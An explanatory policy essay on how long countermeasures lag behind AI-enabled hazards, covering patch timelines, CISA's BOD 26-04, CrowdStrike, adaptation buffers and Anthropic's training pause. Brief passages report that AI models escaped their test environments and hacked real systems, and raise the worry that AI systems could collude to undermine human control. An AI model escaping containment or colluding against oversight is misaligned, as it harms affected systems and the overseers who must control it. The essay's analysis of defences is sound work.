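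Central control makes a fast response possible but doesn't guarantee one. The web host Xserver took two weeks to update its customers' WordPress sites, and X let Grok undress people in photographs for 11 days before restricting the feature, although it could have switched it off at any time.

### Whether the countermeasure needs testing

The US National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a consultation by scientists and engineers for policymakers, explains why defenders may save less time with AI than attackers do. An attacker can use AI for much of the work of finding a flaw, writing an exploit and composing deceptive emails. Defenders have to watch their systems, check whether alarms are real, coordinate several teams and install patches without stopping the business. These tasks are harder to shorten because they involve other people and because mistakes can have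 serious consequences.

Suppose defenders need 30 days to repair a flaw after its disclosure, 10 to write the patch and 20 to test and install it, while attackers need 20 days to write an exploit. Systems are then open to attack for 10 days. If AI lets both sides write code ten times faster, the exploit takes 2 days, but the repair still takes 21 because testing and installation are no faster. The exposure grows to 19 days. To keep it at 10, defenders would also have to cut testing and installation from 20 days to 11.

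The consultation supports this account mainly with reasoning and examples, and acknowledges that there is no widely accepted way to measure what AI adds to attack or defence. It predicts that defenders will do better in the longer term, once they can use AI to check and repair their systems continuously.

The cases mostly fit its explanation. PaperCut released a patch within about a day by leaving out most of the testing, and some customers' logins stopped working. The attacker did test, but on a practice network where failures did no harm. Vaccine developers can't skip most of their testing, because they give their product to healthy people and can't withdraw a dose. NIST spent eight years on its encryption standards, and the candidate SIKE was broken six years into that process, which suggests that the caution was worthwhile.

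The need for testing explains little of the lag in countering deepfakes. A platform can easily restore a picture it removed by mistake, so it has less need to test before removing pictures, yet X ignored every nudity report in the 2024 test.

### Who pays for the delay

That test is the best evidence in any of the cases of what caused a lag, because X removed the same pictures only when it risked a financial penalty for ignoring the report.

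Murphy and Stone apply similar reasoning to what they call trailing-edge organisations, which depend on old software, have few security staff and install patches late. Such organisations are common. In a UK government survey that Murphy and Stone cite, only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and 19 percent had given staff any security training in the past year.

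In their view, this neglect used to be a fairly sensible risk to take. Skilled attackers were scarce, so most weak organisations never faced one. When attacks did happen, customers and the public bore much of the losses. Equifax paid at least $380 million in compensation, or about $2.60 for each person whose records the attackers took.

AI makes patching late riskier by making attacks cheaper. Suppose that 1 in 20 attacks on small schools succeeds and earns the attacker $10,000, an average of $500 per attempt. If each attempt requires $2,000 of skilled work, attackers would lose money. If an AI agent can do the same work for $20, every small school becomes worth attacking, including those that have patched late for years without trouble.

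Murphy and Stone predicted this a year before the PaperCut attacks, in which nearly half of the identified victims were in education. The attacks fit the prediction, although nobody knows whether the attacker wanted money. Murphy and Stone rely on surveys and a few well-known breaches, which are better evidence that neglect is widespread than of how much AI will increase the damage.

Money also affects whether anyone is available to write a fix. Google's Project Zero, a research team that reports flaws mostly to large companies, says vendors fixed 96.9 percent of those flaws before its deadline, normally 90 days. Of the open-source flaws that Anthropic reported, only 12 percent had a known patch by November. Anthropic's reports were far more numerous and some were recent, but the maintainers, many of them volunteers, also had much less paid time to work on fixes.

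The same influence is less clear with vaccines. COVID-19 threatened rich countries, and Pfizer began manufacturing its vaccine before trials ended. Vaccines for the rarer Bundibugyo virus were still underfunded three months into the emergency. But fighting in the region also made trials harder, so funding explains only part of the difference.

### Whether rules force anyone to act

A rule can penalise delay by people who would otherwise not care about it. *To Patch or Not to Patch* (2025), a review of research on why organisations install security updates, lists legal requirements among the main motives, along with the organisation's own needs and its relationship with the software vendor.

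Rules without a penalty are easier to ignore. Years before its breach, Equifax audited how it installed patches and found eight serious deficiencies. The auditors recommended automatic patching and a reliable list of the company's software, and set due dates for the work. Meeting those dates would probably have put most of the measures in place before the attack, but nobody made the company meet them.

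Making a rule also takes time. Congress took about seven years to pass a law on sexual deepfakes, and the US requirement for DNA screening will take full effect almost 21 years after an advisory board proposed one. In both cases the technical countermeasure was ready long before the rule.

The National Academies see the same order of events in the early internet. Companies connected their computers first and treated security as secondary, partly because new capabilities were easy to demonstrate and security was hard to measure. Reporting rules and insurance against cyberattacks came after large break-ins. Nadya Bliss, who co-wrote the consultation, draws the lesson that "incentives are key to developing a robust security ecosystem" (quoted in Galvin, 2026, *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks*).

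Some defenders acted without a legal deadline. WordPress forced its update within hours, and browser makers adopted post-quantum encryption years before governments required it. Both could act easily and had a reputation to protect. Rules seem to matter most where the party able to act loses little by waiting, as X did.

### Whether old equipment can change at all

Some owners want the countermeasure but can't get it. In 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in the widely used encryption software OpenSSL that let attackers steal secrets from servers. The repair was simple, and people who ran ordinary web servers could install it quickly. But manufacturers had also built the affected software into firewalls and industrial controllers, and their customers had to wait weeks for each manufacturer to rebuild and test its product. Murphy and Stone write that customers never got the fix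 if the manufacturer had gone out of business.

When a device can't accept an update, the lag lasts until somebody replaces it. If a factory replaces one fifteenth of its controllers each year, half of them are still old after seven and a half years, and it replaces the last one after 15. If the factory keeps buying unprotected models for the first three years, full replacement takes 18. This is one reason the American encryption migration has a target of 2035, even though browsers have largely switched their key exchange already.

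The new US rules for benchtop DNA machines apply only to new machines, so the old ones remain exempt until they wear out. Downloaded AI models are a harder problem because copies never wear out.

### Early exposure as practice

So far, every day without a countermeasure has counted as a loss. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thinks that some of those days can be useful. In April 2025, Cotra and Narayanan, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, debated what happens when a dangerous capability spreads. (Ajeya Cotra was then an adviser at the funder Open Philanthropy.)

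Narayanan argued that measures meant to keep a danger away entirely tend to fail all at once, leaving people with no experience of smaller versions of it. If weak models spread first, people face weak attacks and can build what he calls an "immune system" that strengthens along with the threat. Experience gained during an early lag could then shorten later, more dangerous ones.

The early internet gives this argument some support. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recall that fifteen-year-olds could once bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Companies responded with safer browsers, automated testing, better patching and payments for people who reported flaws. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the transition was painful and that government action might have reduced the damage.

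Defenders can learn from attacks this way only when the harm is small, visible and recoverable. Many jailbreaks meet those conditions, and in the *Rapid Response* experiment a filter learned to block most similar attacks after seeing one example of each type. Defenders learned nothing from the early cPanel attacks for nine weeks because nobody noticed them. Some harms can't be undone, such as a fatal infection or an eavesdropper's recording of encrypted messages.

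Cotra pressed Narayanan on dangers that don't first appear in a milder form, such as if the first proper trial showed that AI could already talk a high-school student through making smallpox. He answered that testing should reveal the danger earlier, and that he would rather control the materials than pause AI development. But he accepted that some form of pause could be justified if the evidence was strong and freely available models could not do the same. Cotra also doubted that defenders would necessarily win by using AI against AI, since powerful systems might cooperate to undermine human control.

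Small, visible harms don't always lead to better defences. After two earlier Bundibugyo outbreaks, there was still no vaccine ready for human trials. Experian suffered a breach of similar size a few years before its competitor Equifax did, yet Equifax left its own deficiencies in place. Companies tend to spend much more on security after they are attacked themselves, but if many are attacked at once, they will compete for the same scarce specialists. Early exposure therefore lowers later risk only if someone who can build a defence responds in time.

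### How quickly attackers adopt new tools

The slow spread of new technology might be another reason to worry less about lags. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy. Electricity took nearly 40 years to raise productivity noticeably, because factories first had to reorganise their buildings and their work. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for at most 3.5 percent of working hours. If attackers were equally slow to adopt AI, defenders would have years to prepare.

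Narayanan and Kapoor don't extend the argument to attackers. In their later essay, they write that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Their optimism about misuse depends on whether a capability helps defenders more than attackers, and on how well society prepares.

The attacks of 2026 support that distinction. The PaperCut attacker took less than four hours to go from an empty workspace to a real break-in, with no budget to approve or staff to train. *Hackers are mass-exploiting two WordPress vulnerabilities* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AI helped people find the WordPress flaw and develop an exploit for it, and attacks began within 90 minutes of the patch. The organisations that have to change their habits before they benefit from AI are mostly defenders, such as schools and hospitals, so slow adoption can lengthen the lag.

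The objection is still partly right, because a few fast attackers don't show that most criminals have changed their methods. VulnCheck found only a small rise in exploited flaws in the first half of 2026. Google's later count rose much more, but it doesn't show how many of the attacks involved AI. Attackers may also be slower outside computing. Someone planning a biological attack has to obtain materials, use specialised equipment and acquire practical skill, and a model can't supply any of these by itself.

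The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the forecast that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists. If defenders also adopt it quickly, they may lose less time, although they will still have to test what they install.

### What the comparison cannot show

Ten cases are too few to separate the causes. Even if each of the six causes above were simply present or absent, there would be 64 possible combinations, and the cases cover only a handful. The causes also tend to occur together. A factory with old controllers often has nobody watching its network, no automatic updates and no regulator, and any of these could explain its long lag. Only the test on X held nearly everything else constant, and it involved one company and five pictures.

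The cases are also the ones that people noticed and wrote about. *AI as Normal Technology* makes the same criticism of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures and misuse based on news reports. Such a collection omits hazards that somebody quietly removed before they caused harm, which makes lags look longer than they usually are. It also omits hazards that nobody has detected yet, which makes detection look faster than it is.

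The dates also measure different things. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) treats the publication, patching and review of a software flaw as separate events, because none of them alone measures how fast people handled it. The problem is larger across fields. "Ready" means a released patch for PaperCut, an authorised vaccine for COVID-19 and a signed law for deepfakes, and these differ greatly in how much work remains before anyone is safer. The table is therefore better evidence of where each lag arose than of which field responds fastest.

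## Ways to shorten the lag or delay the hazard

Defenders can reduce exposure by deploying countermeasures sooner or by delaying the hazard. Shortening a stage of the lag helps most when that stage is the slowest. Faster patching, for example, would not have helped during the nine weeks when attacks on cPanel went unnoticed. Each measure also has a drawback, usually expense, lower reliability or reduced access to useful tools.

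### Detection: testing models and reporting incidents

A developer can learn what harm a model could help people do by testing it before anyone outside the company has it. Toner points to trials in which AI companies measure how much their models help people make biological weapons. In February 2025, OpenAI reported that its Deep Research system was "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Toner took this as enough warning to start work on defences.

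Companies have commercial reasons to judge their own models leniently, so Anthropic has given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a law requiring such evaluators at every company that builds the most advanced models. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also proposes mandatory risk assessments and independent testing.

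Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supports all of these measures in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). But he expects disputes over whether a given model is too dangerous to release, because methods for assessing the risk are still poor. A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but if it finds none, the testers may just not have found the right way to ask.

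Testing can also cause harm. Testers have to let a model try to break into computers to learn whether it can. Johnson reports that in the summer of 2026, models from several companies escaped their test environments and in some cases hacked real systems. Stricter isolation lowers that risk but makes the tests slower and less realistic.

Incident reports can reveal hazards that the tests missed. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives leading AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, gives manufacturers 24 hours to send a first warning after learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. Both time limits start only when the company learns of the problem, so they would not have shortened the three months in which Anthropic overlooked its April 2026 incident. They could still stop a company from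 withholding a problem it has found. Reporting also takes staff away from the repair, and a leaked report can help attackers.

### Development: preparing before the hazard arrives

Preparation lets people develop countermeasures before a hazard appears, as with vaccine platforms and early access to AI models for software makers. Toner suggests stockpiling protective equipment, developing drugs that work against many viruses, and planning how the economy would recover from large cyberattacks. She offers these as illustrations because she is not an expert in biosecurity or computer security.

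The main drawback of preparing early is that some of the money goes to hazards that never arrive. Suppose spending $10 million on preparation would make a countermeasure ready six months sooner. If the hazard appears and does $20 million of damage a month, preparing saves $120 million. The preparation is worth its cost if the hazard has more than a 1 in 12 chance of appearing. Preparing for a disease like Bundibugyo can be worth the cost for the world as a whole but not for any single funder, because each funder counts only part of the benefit.

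Governments can also prepare rules in advance. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes political institutions as slow and proposes, in part, letting an agency adjust a rule without waiting for a new law. For example, companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones, and an agency could lengthen the wait substantially. This flexibility saves time in an emergency but gives officials a lot of power, so Amodei also wants a defined procedure to prevent arbitrary decisions.

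### Deployment: automatic updates and temporary shields

Automatic updates remove the wait for each owner to act, which is why WordPress could protect many sites within hours. But owners lose control over when their software changes, and a bad update can reach all of them at once. Attackers can also hijack the update system. In 2020, about 18,000 customers of the software company SolarWinds installed an update in which attackers had hidden malicious code.

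A temporary shield, such as a firewall rule, a disabled feature or a server taken offline, blocks the attack without repairing the flaw. Shields are quick because they leave the vulnerable program unchanged. However, broad ones also block legitimate users, and narrow ones can have gaps, as the early WordPress firewall rules did. A shield can protect a system in the days before a patch is ready or tested, but owners who treat it as permanent may stay exposed without knowing it.

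### Deadlines: BOD 26-04

On 10 June 2026, the US cybersecurity agency issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which tells civilian federal agencies how quickly to fix flaws in their systems. CISA (2026) justified it partly by the risk that AI will shorten the time between a patch and the first attacks. The deadline for each flaw depends on the answers to four questions:

- Can people reach the affected system from the internet?
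- Do attackers already exploit the flaw?
- Can they automate the attack?
- Does a successful attack give them full control?

A CISA directive gives US agencies 3 days, 14 days, 60 days or until the next system upgrade to fix a security flaw, according to 陳 (2026), in *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補*. The three-day limit includes weekends and applies when attackers already exploit a flaw on a publicly reachable system and can either automate the attack or gain full control. An agency can also comply by switching the system off or disconnecting it from the internet. Before the directive, CISA usually allowed 14 to 21 days for flaws under attack.

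Agencies make time for the shorter deadlines by postponing less urgent work. CISA examined one large agency and found that 1 percent of its flaws would fall under the three-day limit, while 60 percent could wait for the next upgrade (CyberScoop, *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*). This fits Di Tizio and his co-authors' finding that slow updaters could skip most updates without much added risk.

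But one agency may not be typical. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of exploited flaws, wrote on LinkedIn that he expected three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubted that more than a hundred agencies could meet them. Organisations in general were already falling behind. Verizon found that they fully fixed only 26 percent of the flaws on CISA's list in 2025, down from 38 percent the year before, according to CyberScoop. The median time for completed fixes rose to 43 days.

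Compliance with BOD 26-04 is still unknown because agencies have until 7 December 2026, 180 days after its publication, to meet the new limits. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, set the same deadline for its matching rules.

An earlier directive gives reason for doubt. In December 2024, CISA ordered agencies to adopt a set of security settings for cloud software by June 2025. A government watchdog found that 88 of 102 agencies missed the deadline and 78 still had not complied by February 2026 (Starks, 2026, *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders*). An agency failed if it left out even one required setting, so some of the 78 may have been close to complying. The settings also differ from patches, which agencies install routinely.

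The watchdog blamed CISA's lack of power to enforce its directives, even though they are called binding. Under CISA's previous directive on exploited flaws, agencies had to report their progress but faced no penalty for missing a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

An agency could comply fully and still be breached. CISA listed the PaperCut flaws on the day the large AI-run campaign began, so attackers could have broken in during the three days agencies had to patch. The directive partly allows for this by telling agencies, in the most urgent cases, to check whether attackers got in before the patch.

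### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike makes software that monitors computers for signs of an attack. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent Windows computers a small file with instructions for recognising a new attack technique. The instructions referred to a 21st input value, but the program supplied only 20. The program tried to read the missing value from memory it wasn't allowed to access, and Windows crashed.

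CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had disabled about 8.5 million computers, according to Microsoft. Many could not restart normally, so technicians had to repair them one by one. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion. That is more than the $4 billion often given for the WannaCry attack, although the two estimates cover different victims.

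CrowdStrike's automatic checks passed the faulty file because they also contained a mistake, and the company had not tried the file on a small group of customers first. Careful customers could choose to run an older version of the main program, but this did not protect them because CrowdStrike sent these files to everyone immediately to keep up with changing attack techniques.

CrowdStrike now releases such files in stages and lets customers decide when to receive them. If it had sent the faulty file to 1 percent of the computers and waited an hour, it would probably have crashed about 85,000 of them instead of 8.5 million. The other 99 percent would have gone an hour without the new protection, but very few attacks move fast enough for that hour to matter. Even the WordPress attacks, among the quickest on record, began 90 minutes after the patch.

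### Patching early or testing first

An organisation that receives a patch faces the same choice on a smaller scale. A faulty patch could stop its work, but testing the patch first gives attackers more time.

Suppose 1 patch in 100 has a serious fault that would cost the company $200,000, and testing catches 80 percent of these faults. Testing then saves an average of $1,600 per patch. Suppose also that a break-in costs $1 million. The table shows how long the company can test before the added risk of a break-in outweighs that saving.

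| Situation | Chance of a break-in per day | Expected loss per day of testing | Longest worthwhile test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw that few attackers use | 1 in 10,000 | $100 | 16 days |
| Flaw under mass attack | 1 in 100 | $10,000 | About 4 hours |
| Mass attack, with a shield that stops 90 percent | 1 in 1,000 | $1,000 | About 38 hours |

The numbers are invented, but the hundredfold range shows why a single deadline for every patch would be a mistake. With a temporary shield, a company can test for a day and a half instead of half a morning. A faulty patch would do much more harm at a hospital whose equipment keeps patients alive, so the hospital should test for longer, preferably behind a strong shield.

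Companies rarely know the daily chance of a break-in, and that chance can jump overnight when somebody publishes an exploit. A company that plans two weeks of testing therefore needs a way to end it early.

### Toner's case for adaptation buffers

Some people would rather keep dangerous AI away from criminals and terrorists altogether. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed doing this by tracking advanced chips, protecting the parameters of powerful models from theft, and building safeguards into the models. Toner calls this approach nonproliferation, after the policy of stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

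Toner agrees that terrorists might misuse AI to cause mass deaths but thinks lasting nonproliferation would fail. The cost of building the best model keeps rising, so governments can watch the few companies that can afford it. But the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. A task that requires a world-class computing centre today may run on a high-end gaming chip within a couple of years. The ability to help a novice make smallpox would remain dangerous after better models appear, and more people could afford it every year.

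She compares this to an imaginary world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium each year. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls on AI would likewise become more intrusive as they became less effective.

Toner would instead use the adaptation buffer, the period when leading models have a dangerous ability but widely available ones do not. Companies can lengthen it by delaying the release of open-weight models, and researchers can lengthen it by forecasting dangerous abilities sooner, so that preparation starts earlier. Her plan therefore includes modest access limits, and she disagrees with Hendrycks and his co-authors mainly about whether such limits can last.

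Toner acknowledges most of the weak points in her argument. A new technique could suddenly make already-downloaded models much better at hacking, leaving no buffer. Several dangers could arrive within a few years and overwhelm the people preparing for them. The argument also covers only misuse by people, and Toner is much less confident that societies could adapt to AI systems that escape human control.

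### Is the buffer longer than the lag?

The UK AI Security Institute estimates that open-weight models trail leading models in cyberattack skills by four to seven months, down from a previous gap of six to ten months (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*).

Moody's median of 87 days to patch an exploited flaw is shorter than even the four-month buffer. But half of the patches take longer, and nobody can install a patch until someone has found the flaw and written the fix. The table estimates how many systems would still be unpatched when the buffer ends, assuming that half of the remaining systems get the patch every 87 days.

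| Length of the buffer | Unpatched if the patch is ready on the first day | Unpatched if the patch takes 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 38% | 78% |
| 6 months | 23% | 48% |
| 7 months | 18% | 38% |
| 10 months | 9% | 18% |

The right-hand column is closer to the situation for flaws that AI finds in open-source software, since Anthropic has given maintainers 90 days before publication and most of the flaws it has reported are still unpatched. There, shrinking the buffer from ten months to four raises the share of unpatched flaws from 18 to 78 percent.

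Faster installation could make up for almost all of that loss. If half of the remaining systems got the patch every 14 days instead of every 87, only 21 percent would be unpatched at the end of a four-month buffer, even if the patch took 90 days to write. This would help nearly as much as adding six months to the buffer.

The buffer may be shorter than the Institute estimates. A criminal who jailbreaks a leading model doesn't have to wait for an open-weight one, and a thief who steals a model's parameters can run it without filters. The buffer could also be longer, because a model that scores well on tests may still need work before attackers can use it in a campaign.

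### Who loses access

The National Academies consultation considers three ways to slow the spread of attack skills: controlled access to advanced models, export controls on AI chips, and limits on distributing models. It concludes that these measures may delay the spread but are unlikely to last, because the technology quickly becomes available around the world.

Limits also keep tools from defenders. Anthropic's safeguards blocked most of its test tasks even for users it had cleared for defensive work. A small hospital's only security specialist may lose a tool that could have saved weeks of work, and such a limit does not hinder attackers who already have an unrestricted model.

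Selective access partly addresses this objection by giving defenders the strongest tools first. But companies tend to choose partners they know and can check, which favours large software makers over schools, small firms and volunteer maintainers. Those left out can still benefit from larger partners' patches if they install them. Selective access therefore helps most with software that has a well-staffed maker and automatic updates, and least with custom systems that only their owners can examine.

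A limit also helps more if defenders use the time. If they find and repair few flaws during a six-month restriction, the restriction mostly postpones the attacks. If they do no defensive work, a limit can leave them worse prepared, because they get no practice with the tools that attackers will later have.

### Anthropic slows down

Calls to slow AI development grew during 2026. A letter titled *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve their models more slowly so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". His second essay, published on 30 November, announced three steps by Anthropic.

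| Step | What it postpones |
|---|---|
| Delay the next model's pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January | The existence of a more capable model |
| Hold back general releases of new frontier models until misuse filters improve | Public access to models that already exist |
| Wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on more capable ones | Later models |

Pretraining is the long first phase of training, in which a model learns from a large amount of data. Anthropic wants to use the delay to protect the model's parameters from theft and improve its alignment, or how reliably it follows human intentions and values. Amodei wrote that no incident prompted the delay and that he would extend it if progress by January was too slow.

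Anthropic's CEO called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Investors seemed unworried, as Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

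The AI Futures Project's model estimates a much smaller effect on safety. Lifland writes that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic's staff can still improve their training methods and run smaller experiments during the six weeks. The large training run can use those improvements when it starts in January, so the finished model may be better than the one Anthropic would have trained in November.

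Lifland expects more from the waiting period, because it would apply to each new model. Dewi Gould and J Bostock used the same model of AI progress in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human.)

| Estimated delay to | With a 14-day wait | With a 60- to 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
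| Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | About 2 weeks | About 2 months |
| Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | About 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

The total delay can exceed a single waiting period because several generations of AI models have to wait in turn. The waiting periods don't add up fully, because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly less capable. All of these estimates come from one quantitative model with very uncertain inputs, so their agreement doesn't confirm them. Lifland's figures also assume that the rule stays in place throughout the period of rapid progress.

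Amodei wrote in September that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. By these estimates, his proposals would provide at most a few months. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and says that driving slightly slower is no answer. Lifland wants governments to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate a slowdown with China, because he thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years. Amodei thinks a complete stop is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

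The hold on general releases acts more directly on misuse, though none of these estimates covers it. The hold keeps a finished model from attackers while Anthropic's filters are too weak, but it helps only until another company releases a similar model. That may take a few months, by Amodei's account of the race.

A training delay can also shorten the adaptation buffer. Suppose a dangerous ability would appear in the leading model in January and in open-weight models four months later. If the leader delays training by six weeks and open-weight developers carry on as before, the buffer shrinks from about 17 weeks to 11. Holding back a release avoids this, because the company already has the model and can let defenders use it. The buffer also stays the same if open-weight developers depend on copying the leader and are therefore delayed by six weeks too.

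Anthropic's pause may be better judged by how much safeguards improve during it than by the delay alone. Training a much more capable model is partly a step risk, so postponing it makes it safer only if the safeguards improve in the meantime. Nolan reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, on top of the dozens it had already moved. If these employees make the parameters much harder to steal by January, the six weeks could matter far more than two or three days.

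Outsiders cannot easily check whether an announced pause in pretraining changes a company's plans. One reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. The evaluators now working inside the company may be able to answer that, if Anthropic lets them publish what they find.
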